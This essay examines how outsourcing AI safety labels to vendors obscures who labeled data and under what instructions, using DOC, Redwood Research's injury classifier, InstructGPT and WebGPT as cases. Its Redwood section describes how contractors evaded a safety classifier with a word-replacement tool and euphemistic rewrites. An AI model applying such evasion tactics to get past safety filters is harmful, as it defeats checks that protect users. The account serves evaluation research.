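# Reproducibility and opacity when AI safety data comes from labeling vendors

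## What labeling vendors do and what a research group stops knowing

Much of what researchers know about the safety of AI systems rests on human judgments. To measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a research group shows its answers to people, who mark each one as harmful or harmless. To train a safer chatbot, the group asks people which of two answers is less harmful, which is called a preference comparison. Each judgment is a label, and the person who makes it is a labeler (papers also say annotator, rater, crowdworker or contractor). Even figures that look purely technical depend on labels. For example, a harm classifier's false negative rate is the share of harmful examples that it passes as safe, and labelers usually decided which examples were harmful.

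A study can need thousands of labels, and many groups buy them from labeling vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Sama. These companies recruit and manage labelers and sell their labels to clients. Labeling is now a big business. Meta's 2025 investment in Scale AI valued the company at more than $29 billion, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Mercor, a younger vendor, raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, puts its network at more than 5 million experts and notes that most of its work so far has gone to frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Many labelers are now professionals. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes vendors recruiting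 coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists at rates that can exceed $150 an hour.

A research group that buys labels may not know afterwards who labeled the data, what instructions they followed, or how labelers or labels were filtered out before delivery or release. How much of this information it loses depends mostly on how it buys the labels. On a marketplace such as Upwork or Amazon Mechanical Turk, the group finds and instructs labelers itself. On a vendor's platform, the vendor supplies the labelers and the group sets up the task with the vendor's software. In a managed service, the vendor builds the task, chooses the labelers and delivers finished labels.

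### One label, from definition to published number

Suppose a group wants to know how often a chatbot helps people stalk others. It first defines a harmful answer as one that would help a reader find out where someone lives against that person's wishes. So far the group knows everything about the process, however it buys labeling, unless it asked the vendor to help with the definition. Surge AI offers its managed clients that help, along with recruiting, custom teams of labelers and custom quality controls.

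Someone then has to turn the definition into a task with a question, answer options and worked examples. Small choices in these labeling instructions matter. If there is no "unsure" option, labelers have to choose a side in every doubtful case. A group that uses a marketplace or a vendor's platform makes these choices itself. In a code sample that Surge AI published for its platform, the client sets the instructions, questions, answer options and number of workers per task in a few lines. Under a managed service, the vendor builds the task, and the group knows the final wording only if it asks for a copy and keeps it. Surge AI mentions hate speech projects with more than 50 pages of guidelines. Outsiders seldom see such documents, apart from some leaked files from Scale AI and Surge AI.

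A marketplace gives the group little information about its labelers, but it does let the group tell them apart. Amazon's *Assignment*, the technical description of what Mechanical Turk returns for each answer, lists a code for the worker and the times at which that worker accepted and submitted the task. The code can serve as a persistent labeler identifier, showing which labels came from the same person without giving a name. With it, the group can check whether one fast and careless worker produced a tenth of the dataset. The group won't know the worker's age, country or politics unless it asks.

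A vendor has already recruited the labelers on its platform, but the client can narrow the choice, for instance by requiring labelers to pass an exam. The vendor narrows it too. Surge AI says that its software matches labelers to projects, so that gamers label gaming messages and people with a finance background sort financial data. A dataset's labeler pool, meaning the set of people from whom its labelers were drawn, is therefore a selected part of the vendor's workforce, and a description of the whole workforce may not describe the pool well. Under a managed service, the client may not learn how the vendor made the selection. Huxiu also relays claims of outright misdescription. Its unnamed sources say that some data companies have had experts vouch for synthetic data, meaning data produced by a model. A client that never sees its labelers would find these claims hard to rule out.

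Once work starts, labelers run into cases that nobody anticipated when writing the definition, such as whether it is harmful to explain how public property records work. A labeler asks, somebody decides, and the decision becomes part of the instructions. Scale AI built this exchange into Rapid, a product that clients run themselves. According to Scale AI's *Calibration Workflow*, a client must first send out a small trial batch, and some of the completed tasks are then used to train later labelers and track their performance. Scale AI's *How Rapid Works* adds that labelers comment on the instructions, and that the client should revise the instructions after comparing them with the labelers' answers. A research group that works this way sees the hard cases and settles them itself, but in a managed service, a project manager at the vendor may settle them. The group may then not know which instructions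 the labelers ended up following. This loss is probably the easiest to overlook, because the group still has its original instructions and can print them in the paper in good faith.

On Mechanical Turk, the research group then removes bad work itself by approving or rejecting each answer. Rejected answers stay in the record with the time of rejection, so the group can report how many there were and test whether including them changes the result. On a vendor's platform, the usual tool for finding bad work is the gold standard, a question whose correct answer the client has already set. Surge AI has every worker on a project complete the client's gold standards and shows the client how well they did. In a managed service, the vendor can design the checks, and Surge AI's list of them includes outlier detection and "AI-assisted labeling".

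This kind of filtering makes sense for photographs of traffic lights, but harm is harder to judge. If four labelers pass an answer about property records and a fifth marks it harmful, the fifth may have been clicking at random, or may once have had a stalker and noticed a risk the others missed. An outlier check can't distinguish between these cases. If the vendor drops the fifth label before delivery, the file wrongly shows that the labelers all agreed.

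The vendor delivers a file at the end, and Scale AI's *Get a Task*, a public specification, shows what it can contain. Each task has codes for the task, project and batch, the times of creation and completion, the conversation, and the labels, which in one sample include a "safety" score of 3. The file can also include the question's wording, since Scale AI's *Annotation* defines a label as the "end-result from contributors" together with the question title and description they saw. But the specification has no dedicated field for who labeled the task or how many people produced that score. It does allow custom metadata, and a contract may well provide more than the public default.

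Under the same specification, a task can come back with a report of sensitive content, for example that the prompt promotes violence, instead of the conversation and its labels. In a safety dataset, the missing rows could be the worst ones, which would make the model look safer than it is. The client can at least count the missing rows, because the reports arrive with the tasks, and a client with a safety project can presumably arrange for labelers who handle such text.

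The group now counts the harmful marks, divides by the number of answers, and publishes a percentage.

### What the labelers don't know

Secrecy also affects the labelers, who may never have heard of the vendor that a paper names. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* cites a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found that some Kenyan labelers on the site Remotasks did not know it belonged to Scale AI. Some did not know what their labels were for, and projects had code names such as "Crab Generation" and "Pillbox Bratwurst". Privacy International also repeats speculation that Surge AI hires through DataAnnotation.tech, which Bianet lists as a separate company.

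Someone who believes they are screening messages for a children's game will call more things harmful than someone who believes they are testing a tool for adults. If the instructions leave out the purpose, each labeler has to guess it, and the guess affects what their labels mean. A researcher who later wonders how labelers understood a question can't easily ask them, since neither side knows who the other is and the labelers may have signed nondisclosure agreements.

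*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. In the survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they weren't adequately trained. Of those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The percentages shouldn't be applied to safety labeling, because a union and an advocacy group ran the survey, the sample is small, and it covers all kinds of data work. But they are a reason to doubt that labeling always follows the written instructions.

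### A small example: the DOC experiments

A paper from outside AI safety shows these losses in a case small enough to examine in full. In *DOC*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022) present a program that has a language model write stories of about 3,500 words from a detailed outline. To test whether these stories were better than an older system's, they bought about $4,000 worth of labels from Surge AI, some through its platform and some through its managed service.

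For the main comparison, the researchers wrote the labeling task themselves. Three labelers saw each pair of passages side by side and said which was more interesting, which had the more coherent plot and which kept closer to the outline. The paper shows the screen the labelers used and gives their pay, $1.20 per annotation, which was meant to come to about $20 an hour. From these details, a reader can work out that the pay rate allowed 3.6 minutes per annotation, though each passage ran to between 1,000 and 1,500 words. If one annotation means one completed form, labelers who kept to the estimate were skimming.

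The paper gives much less detail about who did the labeling. It repeats Surge AI's description of its workers as "highly skilled and educated native speakers" and adds that the researchers applied no further filters. Surge AI uses the same phrase to advertise its workforce to customers. Because the phrase describes everyone the vendor employs, readers learn nothing specific about the people who read these stories.

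Yang and colleagues also give evidence that the choice of labelers mattered. In preliminary experiments, they asked labelers whether a human wrote a given story. Workers on Mechanical Turk said yes for 70 to 80% of the stories, and workers on Surge AI for 30%, so the researchers dropped the question. If they had tried only one pool, they could have published its figure with no sign that anything was wrong.

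Inter-rater agreement, the usual check on label quality, would not necessarily have alerted the researchers to a problem. It measures how often labelers give the same item the same label. Researchers often correct it for chance, since two people flipping coins between "harmful" and "harmless" will agree half the time. On the corrected scale in the DOC paper, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main comparisons scored between 0.15 and 0.42, which is low but better than in the researchers' previous study, where most values were below 0.1. The researchers credit Surge AI and a more focused task for the improvement, but both changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the labels were correct, because labelers who share a blind spot will also agree.

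The researchers used the managed service for a second experiment. Surge AI built the task to their instructions and brought the same 20 labelers back for five phases, in which the labelers wrote a premise, edited the story plans and compared the results. This cost $1,000, including the labelers' pay. The paper shows the screens for all five phases, so readers can see most of the instructions. It doesn't report how Surge AI picked the 20 labelers, or whether any of them dropped out or had their work removed.

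Any labelers Surge AI discarded probably don't undermine the finding much. When asked which system gave them more control, 16 people (80%) chose DOC and 1 (5%) chose the older system. Surge AI would have had to discard about 15 people who all preferred the older system for the full group to have been tied. A lead of 11 to 9 would be less reliable, because discarding two or three labelers could have produced it.

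### Reanalysis and replication

Yang and colleagues released all their annotations, so anyone can reanalyze the same labels. A reanalysis can catch an arithmetic error or a badly chosen statistical test. If the release includes persistent labeler identifiers, it can also show that a result depends on two or three people. But a reanalysis can't change who did the labeling, what instructions they received or how the data was filtered. If the group had released only the Mechanical Turk answers about human authorship, every reanalysis would have confirmed that labelers judged at least 70% of the stories to be written by humans.

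A replication collects new labels by the same procedure and checks whether the result holds, so a second group needs the procedure as well as the data. It could come fairly close to replicating DOC's main comparison, because the screening, the pay, the vendor and the number of labelers per pair are public. It would have to hire Surge AI to repeat the managed experiment, and hope that the company still picks people the way it did in 2022.

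A research group can't always return to the same vendor either. Huxiu reports that model makers have blacklisted vendors after finding their data in disorder. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost its work with Meta because of a security breach. A team at Meta that wanted to repeat a study with Mercor's labelers would have had to find other people. If the result changed, the team could not easily tell whether the first result was wrong or the new labelers judged differently. In the DOC experiments, a change of labelers coincided with a shift of at least 40 percentage points.

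## Redwood Research's injury classifier: a label option removed by mistake

In a study by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, an answer option was removed from the labeling form by mistake. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training could make a system avoid one kind of failure almost without exception. The researchers chose a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe: a program that continues stories must never injure a character.

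In the program, a language model that the researchers trained on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth. A classifier then estimates the probability that the proposed sentence contains an injury. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program discards the sentence and the language model tries again, up to 100 times. The failure that matters is an injury the classifier doesn't detect.

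To reduce these failures, the researchers used adversarial training, in which people look for examples of injury that the classifier misses and the researchers add them to the training data. In the first round, labelers wrote these examples by hand. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the third, labelers rewrote violent snippets with a tool that suggested replacement words. The researchers trained four classifiers, a baseline and one from each round, on the same number of snippets to keep the comparison fair.

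Throughout the project, people had to decide what counted as an injury. In Filan's (2022) interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the lead author explained that if another model could tell whether a rewritten sentence still contained an injury, Redwood should have used that model as its classifier.

### The labeling process

Labelers read each snippet and said whether its last sentence contained an injury. Under the core rule, which took up one short paragraph, a sentence counted if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. The researchers sent every labeler a document with further edge cases, and the paper links to it. One edge case was zombies,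 which don't quite qualify as living persons, according to *AI Alignment Research*, a case study on the website of the vendor, Surge AI.

Ziegler and colleagues also describe their labelers in more detail than the DOC paper does. Redwood found more than 100 people through Upwork, Surge AI and a Facebook post, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Redwood's staff sometimes helped with the labeling. Labelers had to match the staff's answers on ten gold standard snippets, and Redwood audited some of their other work. The researchers don't report how many of the 25 came from Surge AI, or what anyone earned. In a checklist at the end of the paper, they wrote that they had no access to hourly pay figures because they had contracted the labeling to a third party.

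Labelers could normally choose "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". In training, the researchers treated "Unsure" as an injury because they wanted a cautious classifier. They also broke ties toward injury, so if one labeler marked a training snippet "Unsure", another marked it "No", and no staff member had labeled it, the snippet counted as an injury.

To test the classifiers, the researchers generated 100,033 new snippets. Two people labeled each one, and a third settled any disagreement. This time the form offered only "Yes" and "No", without "Unsure". The paper attributes the change to a miscommunication with the vendor and doesn't say which side misunderstood. The forms probably differed because Surge AI's labelers worked in the company's own interface, while others used a website Redwood had built. The researchers then removed "Unsure" from their adversarial test set as well, to keep the test data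 consistent.

A client can notice this kind of error, because more than 200,000 labels must have come back without a single "Unsure". If a project manager had instead messaged labelers to ignore poisonings, the file would have looked normal.

### How much the missing option matters

The labelers found injuries in 2,447 of the test snippets. The final classifier missed 2 of them, a false negative rate of 0.08%. The baseline also missed 2, and no classifier missed more than 3.

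The effect of an "Unsure" option would have depended on how the researchers treated those answers. If they had counted them as injuries, as their training rule did, some doubtful snippets that labelers marked "No" would have become injuries, and any of those that the classifier had passed would have become misses. If they had excluded doubtful snippets, some of the recorded misses might have disappeared. The paper doesn't estimate how either choice would have changed the 0.08%.

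Suppose the final classifier passed ten borderline snippets that labelers marked "No" but would have marked as injuries on a different form. The number of misses would then rise from two to 12, out of 2,457 injurious snippets. That is a miss rate of 0.49%, six times the published rate, even though ten snippets are only 0.01% of the test set. The false positive rate, the share of harmless snippets that the classifier rejects, would stay at 24.5% because it is based on about 24,000 rejected snippets.

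Ten is a guess for illustration, and the true number could be zero. The classifier passed roughly 73,700 of the snippets that labelers marked "No", so ten borderline ones could easily be among them. But it would probably have stopped most borderline snippets, because the researchers had trained it to treat doubtful cases as injuries and set the threshold so low that it rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%.

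The published count of misses could also be too high, because a reader with a stricter definition of injury could say that the final classifier missed nothing. The paper prints the four test snippets that at least one of the four classifiers missed, with the researchers' judgment of each. They call only one clearly injurious, a sentence that mentions a dead character, and the final classifier caught it. The final classifier did miss a remark that a man "didn't look so good" the last time someone saw him, though he may have been drunk, and a line about remembering a past life, which implies that somebody once died.

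Even with perfect labels, two misses would be too few to estimate a rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for 2 in 2,447 runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The hypothetical 0.49% lies outside this range, so a handful of disputed labels could shift the estimate more than sampling error would, and the confidence interval wouldn't account for that.

The claim that the classifier missed fewer than 1% of injuries looks safe, since overturning it would take 23 additional misses. But one additional miss would push the rate above 0.1%. Surge AI describes Redwood's goal as 99.999% reliability, and at that level a single doubtful label among 100,000 can decide whether a system passes.

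The researchers had good safeguards against ordinary mistakes. A second label catches misclicks, and a tie-breaker settles cases where two people read a sentence differently. Neither can replace a missing option, because all three people face the same two choices. But the disagreements preserve some of the lost information, since people often disagree about cases that at least one of them finds doubtful. In the main test set, the two labelers disagreed on 391 snippets, which is only 0.39% of the total but equal to 16% of the number of injuries. If one in 39 of these snippets ended up as a "No" and got past the classifier, the ten hypothetical cases would exist.

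Redwood also released its classifiers, its story generator and all its adversarial datasets. The paper's note on public access doesn't list the 100,033 ordinary test snippets, but another group could sample new ones from the public fan fiction archive using the procedure in the paper. Because Redwood disclosed the mistake, that group would know to restore the "Unsure" option and could then count how many doubtful snippets the classifier passes.

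### From missed snippets to a failure rate in use

The researchers cared most about how often the whole system would let an injury through, which the classifier's false negative rate doesn't measure. Some prompts lead to violence almost every time, so the language model may need dozens of attempts before the classifier accepts one, and the classifier could miss an injury on each attempt.

To allow for this, the researchers gave each test snippet a weight of 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of 100 new continuations of the same prompt that the classifier accepts. For example, if it accepts half of them, the weight is 2. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the missed injuries divided by the total weight of all accepted snippets. This rate was about 2.2 failures per 100,000 sentences for the final classifier and 3.0 for the baseline, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

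The weights make the estimate more relevant but also more sensitive to single labels. They ranged from 1 to 100 in the test set, so one disputed label on a violent prompt can count as much as a hundred on peaceful ones. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that their intervals are probably too narrow, because the few misses in the test likely don't include some rare ones with high weights.

They concluded from these figures only that adversarial training had not made the classifier worse on ordinary stories. This claim depends less on the labels than the 0.08% does, because all four classifiers were scored against the same labels. Ten doubtful snippets that every classifier missed would have added ten misses to each count and left the comparison unchanged. But only one of the four printed misses was shared by all four classifiers. Additional doubtful snippets could have counted against some classifiers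 and not others, and because the counts were only 2, 3, 2 and 2, even a small imbalance would be noticeable.

### Robustness measured in working time

The second main result concerns deliberate attacks. Labelers started from a violent snippet and edited it, keeping the injury, until the classifier's score fell below the threshold. The rewriting tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and offered plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. Two other labelers, and a third if they disagreed, checked that the edited snippet still contained an injury. The researchers divided total working time by the number of successful attacks. In the table, the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

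| Time per successful attack | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

Adversarial training thus roughly doubled the attackers' work, with or without the tool. The experiment with the tool was careful. Over 14 days of data collection, each attacker faced the classifiers in random order, a new one each day, without knowing which it was. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the threshold always appeared as 5%. Attackers clocked in and out, and the website clocked them out after five idle minutes. The paper gives less detail about how the smaller experiment without the tool assigned people to classifiers, and its result is less precise. The work increased by a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

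With this design, most of what a reader doesn't know about the attackers shouldn't affect the comparison. If they had all worked at half the speed, the times would have been 26 and 52 minutes instead of 13 and 26, and the final classifier would still have taken twice as long to fool. Random assignment also meant that only chance could have put the quickest people on one classifier.

The design doesn't keep the time per attack from depending on who wrote the attacks and how they were paid. Surge AI put together a special team and found that people did best if they had a background in creative writing, understood some machine learning and had the patience to keep trying. The team's first tricks, such as euphemisms and double negatives, failed, but it later found strategies that worked, such as calling blood "wine-colored wetness". An attack might have taken an hour for a team without these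 skills, or five minutes for one with better tactics. Pay could matter too, since people paid a fixed sum per attack have more reason to hurry than people paid by the hour. A group that wanted to replicate the 26-minute figure couldn't match the original pay, because Redwood itself didn't know the hourly rate.

The minutes also depend on what counts as a successful attack. Ziegler and colleagues write that many fairly borderline attacks received a "Yes" because labelers could no longer choose "Unsure". Labelers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial examples, 26 times the share in the main test set. Borderline attacks were also more frequent against the tougher classifiers. Suppose 20% of the successful attacks on the baseline were borderline, and 40% of those on the final classifier. Counting only the clear injuries would raise the baseline's time from 13 minutes to 16 and the final classifier's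 from 26 to 43. The final classifier's time would then be 2.7 times the baseline's instead of twice, so with these invented shares, removing "Unsure" would have made adversarial training look less effective than it was.

The researchers' own attacks show how much the results depend on the attacker. Using the same tool as the contractors, one researcher took about an hour to get past the classifier with a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The contractors' attacks mostly hinted at injuries. The 26 minutes reported for the final classifier is the average time the contractors needed for these mostly much milder attacks, but a reader could easily think it applies to failures like the exploding heart.

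### Redwood's reassessment

Redwood became more critical of the project within months. Ziegler told Filan in August 2022 that the results were "a little bit disappointing". In September he published a fuller reassessment under his username. dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, wrote that the work had fallen well short of its target and that the original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures or eliminated the worst ones. After the paper came out, a colleague took about 40 minutes to find another blatant failure, in which the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10% for an example with exploding eyes.

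The reassessment also gives reason to read less into the doubling of attack time. The contractors had found a few simple tactics and used them repeatedly, and Redwood had updated the classifier only once while it collected attacks with the tool. Dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot the telltale signs of these particular attacks. The contractors Redwood timed had much the same tool and instructions as those who had written the training attacks, and many were probably the same people, since 25 people supplied nearly all the labels. Random assignment made the comparison fair for these attackers, but people with different habits might have found the final classifier no harder to fool than the baseline.

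Dmz didn't blame the contractors for the mild attacks, because Redwood had told them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. They therefore moved toward the border of what counted as an injury. In a typical example, a woman who has just slit someone's throat tells a companion that "you made it look so damned easy yesterday". The reader has to infer that the companion killed somebody the day before. Rewarding contractors for the most blatant injuries would have produced different training data and a different number of minutes.

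The definition of injury caused similar trouble and probably did more harm than the missing option. Ziegler told Filan that it was too broad. Counting ambiguous cases as injuries made sense in training, where it gave the classifier a safety margin, but in testing it required the classifier to get very subtle cases right. He wished Redwood had tested against a narrow definition of catastrophe and trained against a wider one. An "Unsure" option would have helped separate the two definitions, but only if the researchers had dropped, for the test, their training rule of counting every "Unsure" as an injury. Otherwise, the borderline cases would have stayed in.

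Redwood didn't relabel the test set. Ziegler told Filan that getting two labels for each of 100,000 snippets had already been "kind of expensive", and most of the changes he had in mind would have meant starting over. The team moved on to simple tasks that a computer can check, because these give much faster feedback than human contractors. Shlegeris and Greenblatt later recalled in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that everyone working on adversarial training eventually left Redwood, basically because the project wasn't going very well. Finding out how the "Unsure" option got lost would now mean tracking down former staff or asking the vendor.

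## OpenAI's InstructGPT and WebGPT, and what later model reports say about labelers

Redwood couldn't report what its labelers earned because a third party had contracted them, but a research group can buy labels and still know more about its labelers than that. For WebGPT (2021) and InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI got labelers from Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI, and its researchers described them in enough detail for readers to work out how far the results depend on them.

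The better known study, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), produced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. First, labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Labelers then ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. The main test also relied on labelers, who preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

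### How OpenAI chose the labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked model outputs by quality. The researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it couldn't legally hire by demographic group. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags and rankings and a 6 for the writing, though the final choice was subjective.

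A test like this selects for careful people, but also for people who already judge the way OpenAI's researchers do, since OpenAI probably would not have hired a candidate who disagreed with them on a third of the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves. They don't report how many candidates failed the test, or how many of the 40 labelers came from Scale AI.

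Nineteen people, about half the team, answered a voluntary survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each, and Americans 17%. These percentages fit 18 answers to the nationality question, which would make 22% four people. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can link responses to labels and check, for instance, whether the Americans judged political answers differently from everyone else.

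### Different instructions for training and testing

Ouyang and colleagues print long excerpts from their labeling instructions and link to the full text. The excerpts cover the final evaluation, where labelers usually had to rank a truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one. They could make an exception if the other answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or loan applications. In borderline cases, they were told to pick the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

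In training, the priorities were reversed, and helpfulness to the user came first. If a user asks for a defamatory post about a neighbor, a labeler following the training rule should rank a well-written post above a polite refusal, while one following the evaluation rule should rank the refusal higher. The same person could give opposite labels to the same two answers and follow the instructions both times, and a researcher who had only the labels would probably mistake this for carelessness.

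The training rule also helps explain one of the study's main safety findings. InstructGPT usually did what users asked even if it could cause harm, and when users told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. OpenAI had told labelers to put the user's wishes first, but a reader who hadn't seen the instructions might conclude that the labelers didn't mind toxic text. InstructGPT also hedges too much, and the researchers suspect this is because they told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

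The instructions changed during the project, and labelers could ask the researchers about edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's researchers therefore knew how they had settled these cases, but the paper doesn't reproduce the chat.

One change was to drop a question asking labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the output. The researchers replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violence, denigrated a protected group or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on the customer-assistant question, but violence, sexual content and denigration were too rare to show statistically significant differences between the models. The 85% figure therefore measures overall preference and is only weak evidence about harm.

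### Agreement and the held-out labelers

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, with a margin of 1.5 points. If every comparison had two equally likely answers, chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.45, slightly above the best result in the DOC experiments. The uncorrected figure is close to the 73% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues cite among researchers who judged summaries in an earlier study, so the task may leave room for reasonable people to disagree.

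These disagreements are mostly invisible in the training data, because OpenAI saved money by having only one person label most comparisons. If those comparisons were like the ones used to measure agreement, a second labeler would have contradicted about 27% of them, but the data doesn't show which ones.

A model trained on 40 people's rankings might learn only the tastes of those 40. To test this, the researchers hired held-out labelers, who had produced none of the training data. They came from the same two sources as the training labelers but didn't take the screening test. The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did.

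The researchers also divided the original team of labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings from four groups, and used the models to predict the fifth group's rankings. The models predicted correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose rankings they had been trained on. This test required a persistent identifier for each labeler, which a vendor may not supply.

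Both results make it unlikely that InstructGPT owes its lead to the quirks of a few people. But the held-out test isn't an independent replication, because the same researchers ran it on outputs from the same models, presumably under the same instructions. If Upwork and Scale AI both attract people who like long, confident answers, the held-out labelers would have shared that taste, and the result would have held up because of it rather than because the answers were better. An independent group would recruit labelers elsewhere and generate new outputs, which would require access to the models and to similar prompts from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues call their experiment preliminary and don't say how many held-out labelers took part.

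Oddly, the unscreened labelers agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did, 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). The two groups' ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The researchers don't explain it. The unscreened labelers may have compared outputs that differed more, or people chosen for their sensitivity may notice more in a text and so find more to disagree about. Higher agreement doesn't show that the unscreened group labeled better.

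The preference for InstructGPT is so large that different labelers would probably share it. For GPT-3 to tie, a new team would have to reverse 35 of every 100 judgments. Judgments in the DOC experiments did shift that much, but they were guesses about who had written a story, not preferences between two answers.

### WebGPT and the effective number of labelers

WebGPT, an OpenAI system from the year before, answers questions by searching the web and quoting what it finds. To train and test it, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) collected about 6,200 demonstrations, in which people answered questions using the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons between two answers. They started with 10 freelancers from Upwork, who provided about 25% of the data, then added 46 contractors through Surge AI, who provided the rest.

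New labelers went through a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers completed about 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to every labeler. Labelers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of the two called a tie. In the acknowledgments, Nakano and colleagues thank 35 of the 56 contractors by name, including all ten from Upwork, though a few appear only by first name. Hiring through Surge AI evidently didn't require OpenAI to keep the labelers anonymous.

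Nakano and colleagues also report that the top five contractors provided about half of the data. A comparison took about 10 minutes and a demonstration about 15, so the dataset took roughly 5,100 hours to produce. If the five worked half of those hours, they averaged about 510 hours each, or 13 full-time weeks.

A team of 56 in which five people do half the work is less varied than 56 people with equal shares. The effective number of labelers measures the difference. Write each person's share of the data as *s*, square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total:

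effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*₅₆²)

The effective number would be 56 if everyone had done an equal share and 1 if one person had done everything. Nakano and colleagues don't give each person's share, but we can calculate a maximum from the totals. The effective number is highest when the work is split as evenly as those totals allow, with 10% for each of the top five people and about 0.98% for each of the other 51. The squares of these shares add up to 5 × 0.1² + 51 × 0.0098², or about 0.055, so the maximum is 1 divided by 0.055, or about 18.

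The true number could be much lower. If one contractor had provided 30% of the data and the next four 5% each, the number would be 9.5. At Redwood, where 25 of more than 100 people supplied over 95% of the labels, the same method gives a maximum of about 28.

The effective number of labelers matters if their tastes differ. Suppose the rates at which individual labelers prefer WebGPT's answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 56 equal contributors, the choice of people alone would give the team's average a standard error of 1.3 points. The error would be 2.4 points with an effective number of 18, and 3.2 with 9.5. Collecting thousands more comparisons from the same people wouldn't reduce this error.

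This affects the claim that the best WebGPT model writes better answers than people using the same browser. Labelers preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, six points above an even split. With the invented spread of tastes, that lead would be 2.5 times the standard error if the effective number of labelers were 18. If it were 9.5, the lead would be less than twice the standard error, too small by the usual statistical standard to rule out chance in who did the labeling. The evaluation may also have had a different mix of labelers from the full dataset, and the paper doesn't report that mix.

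Nakano and colleagues write in their abstract that their model's answers are "preferred by humans". "Preferred by contractors from Upwork and Surge AI under OpenAI's criteria" would be more exact. A higher effective number of contributors wouldn't make the broader wording correct, because even a thousand equal contributors from these two sources would all be people who take online contract work. The researchers report that most of their contractors had at least an undergraduate degree.

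In a second evaluation, Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. They hired new contractors, gave them much shorter instructions and removed the references from WebGPT's answers. The new contractors preferred WebGPT 69% of the time, so the original contractors' habits can't explain its success. The researchers still trust this result less than the earlier 56%, because the short instructions leave it unclear which criteria people used, and the two kinds of answer differed in style, so labelers might have guessed which was which.

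The two sets of instructions also gave "accurate" different meanings. The original labelers judged whether reliable references or common knowledge supported a claim, and they didn't have to do their own research. The new contractors had no references and were told to check doubtful claims with a search engine. Readers can see this difference because the paper prints the short instructions in full and links to the long ones. OpenAI also released a set of the comparisons, so others can reanalyze them.

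### Later model reports

Labeling soon grew much larger. Meta collected more than one million comparisons for Llama 2 (2023). At WebGPT's pace of ten minutes per comparison, one person working full-time would need about 80 years to make a million, though Meta's labelers may have been much faster.

Meta has since become less open about such work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had disclosed its instructions for creating data, among other things, by 2024 but no longer did so in 2025, when its main model was Llama 4. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*).

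OpenAI has also become less open about its labelers. In the system card for o3, a 2025 model, the company mentions data from "human trainers". (A system card describes a model's training and safety tests.) Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* contains the company's answers to a questionnaire about the same model. When asked for its main sources of human-generated data, the instructions it gave workers, and their pay, location and protections, OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" each time. Its researchers had answered most of these questions for InstructGPT three years earlier.

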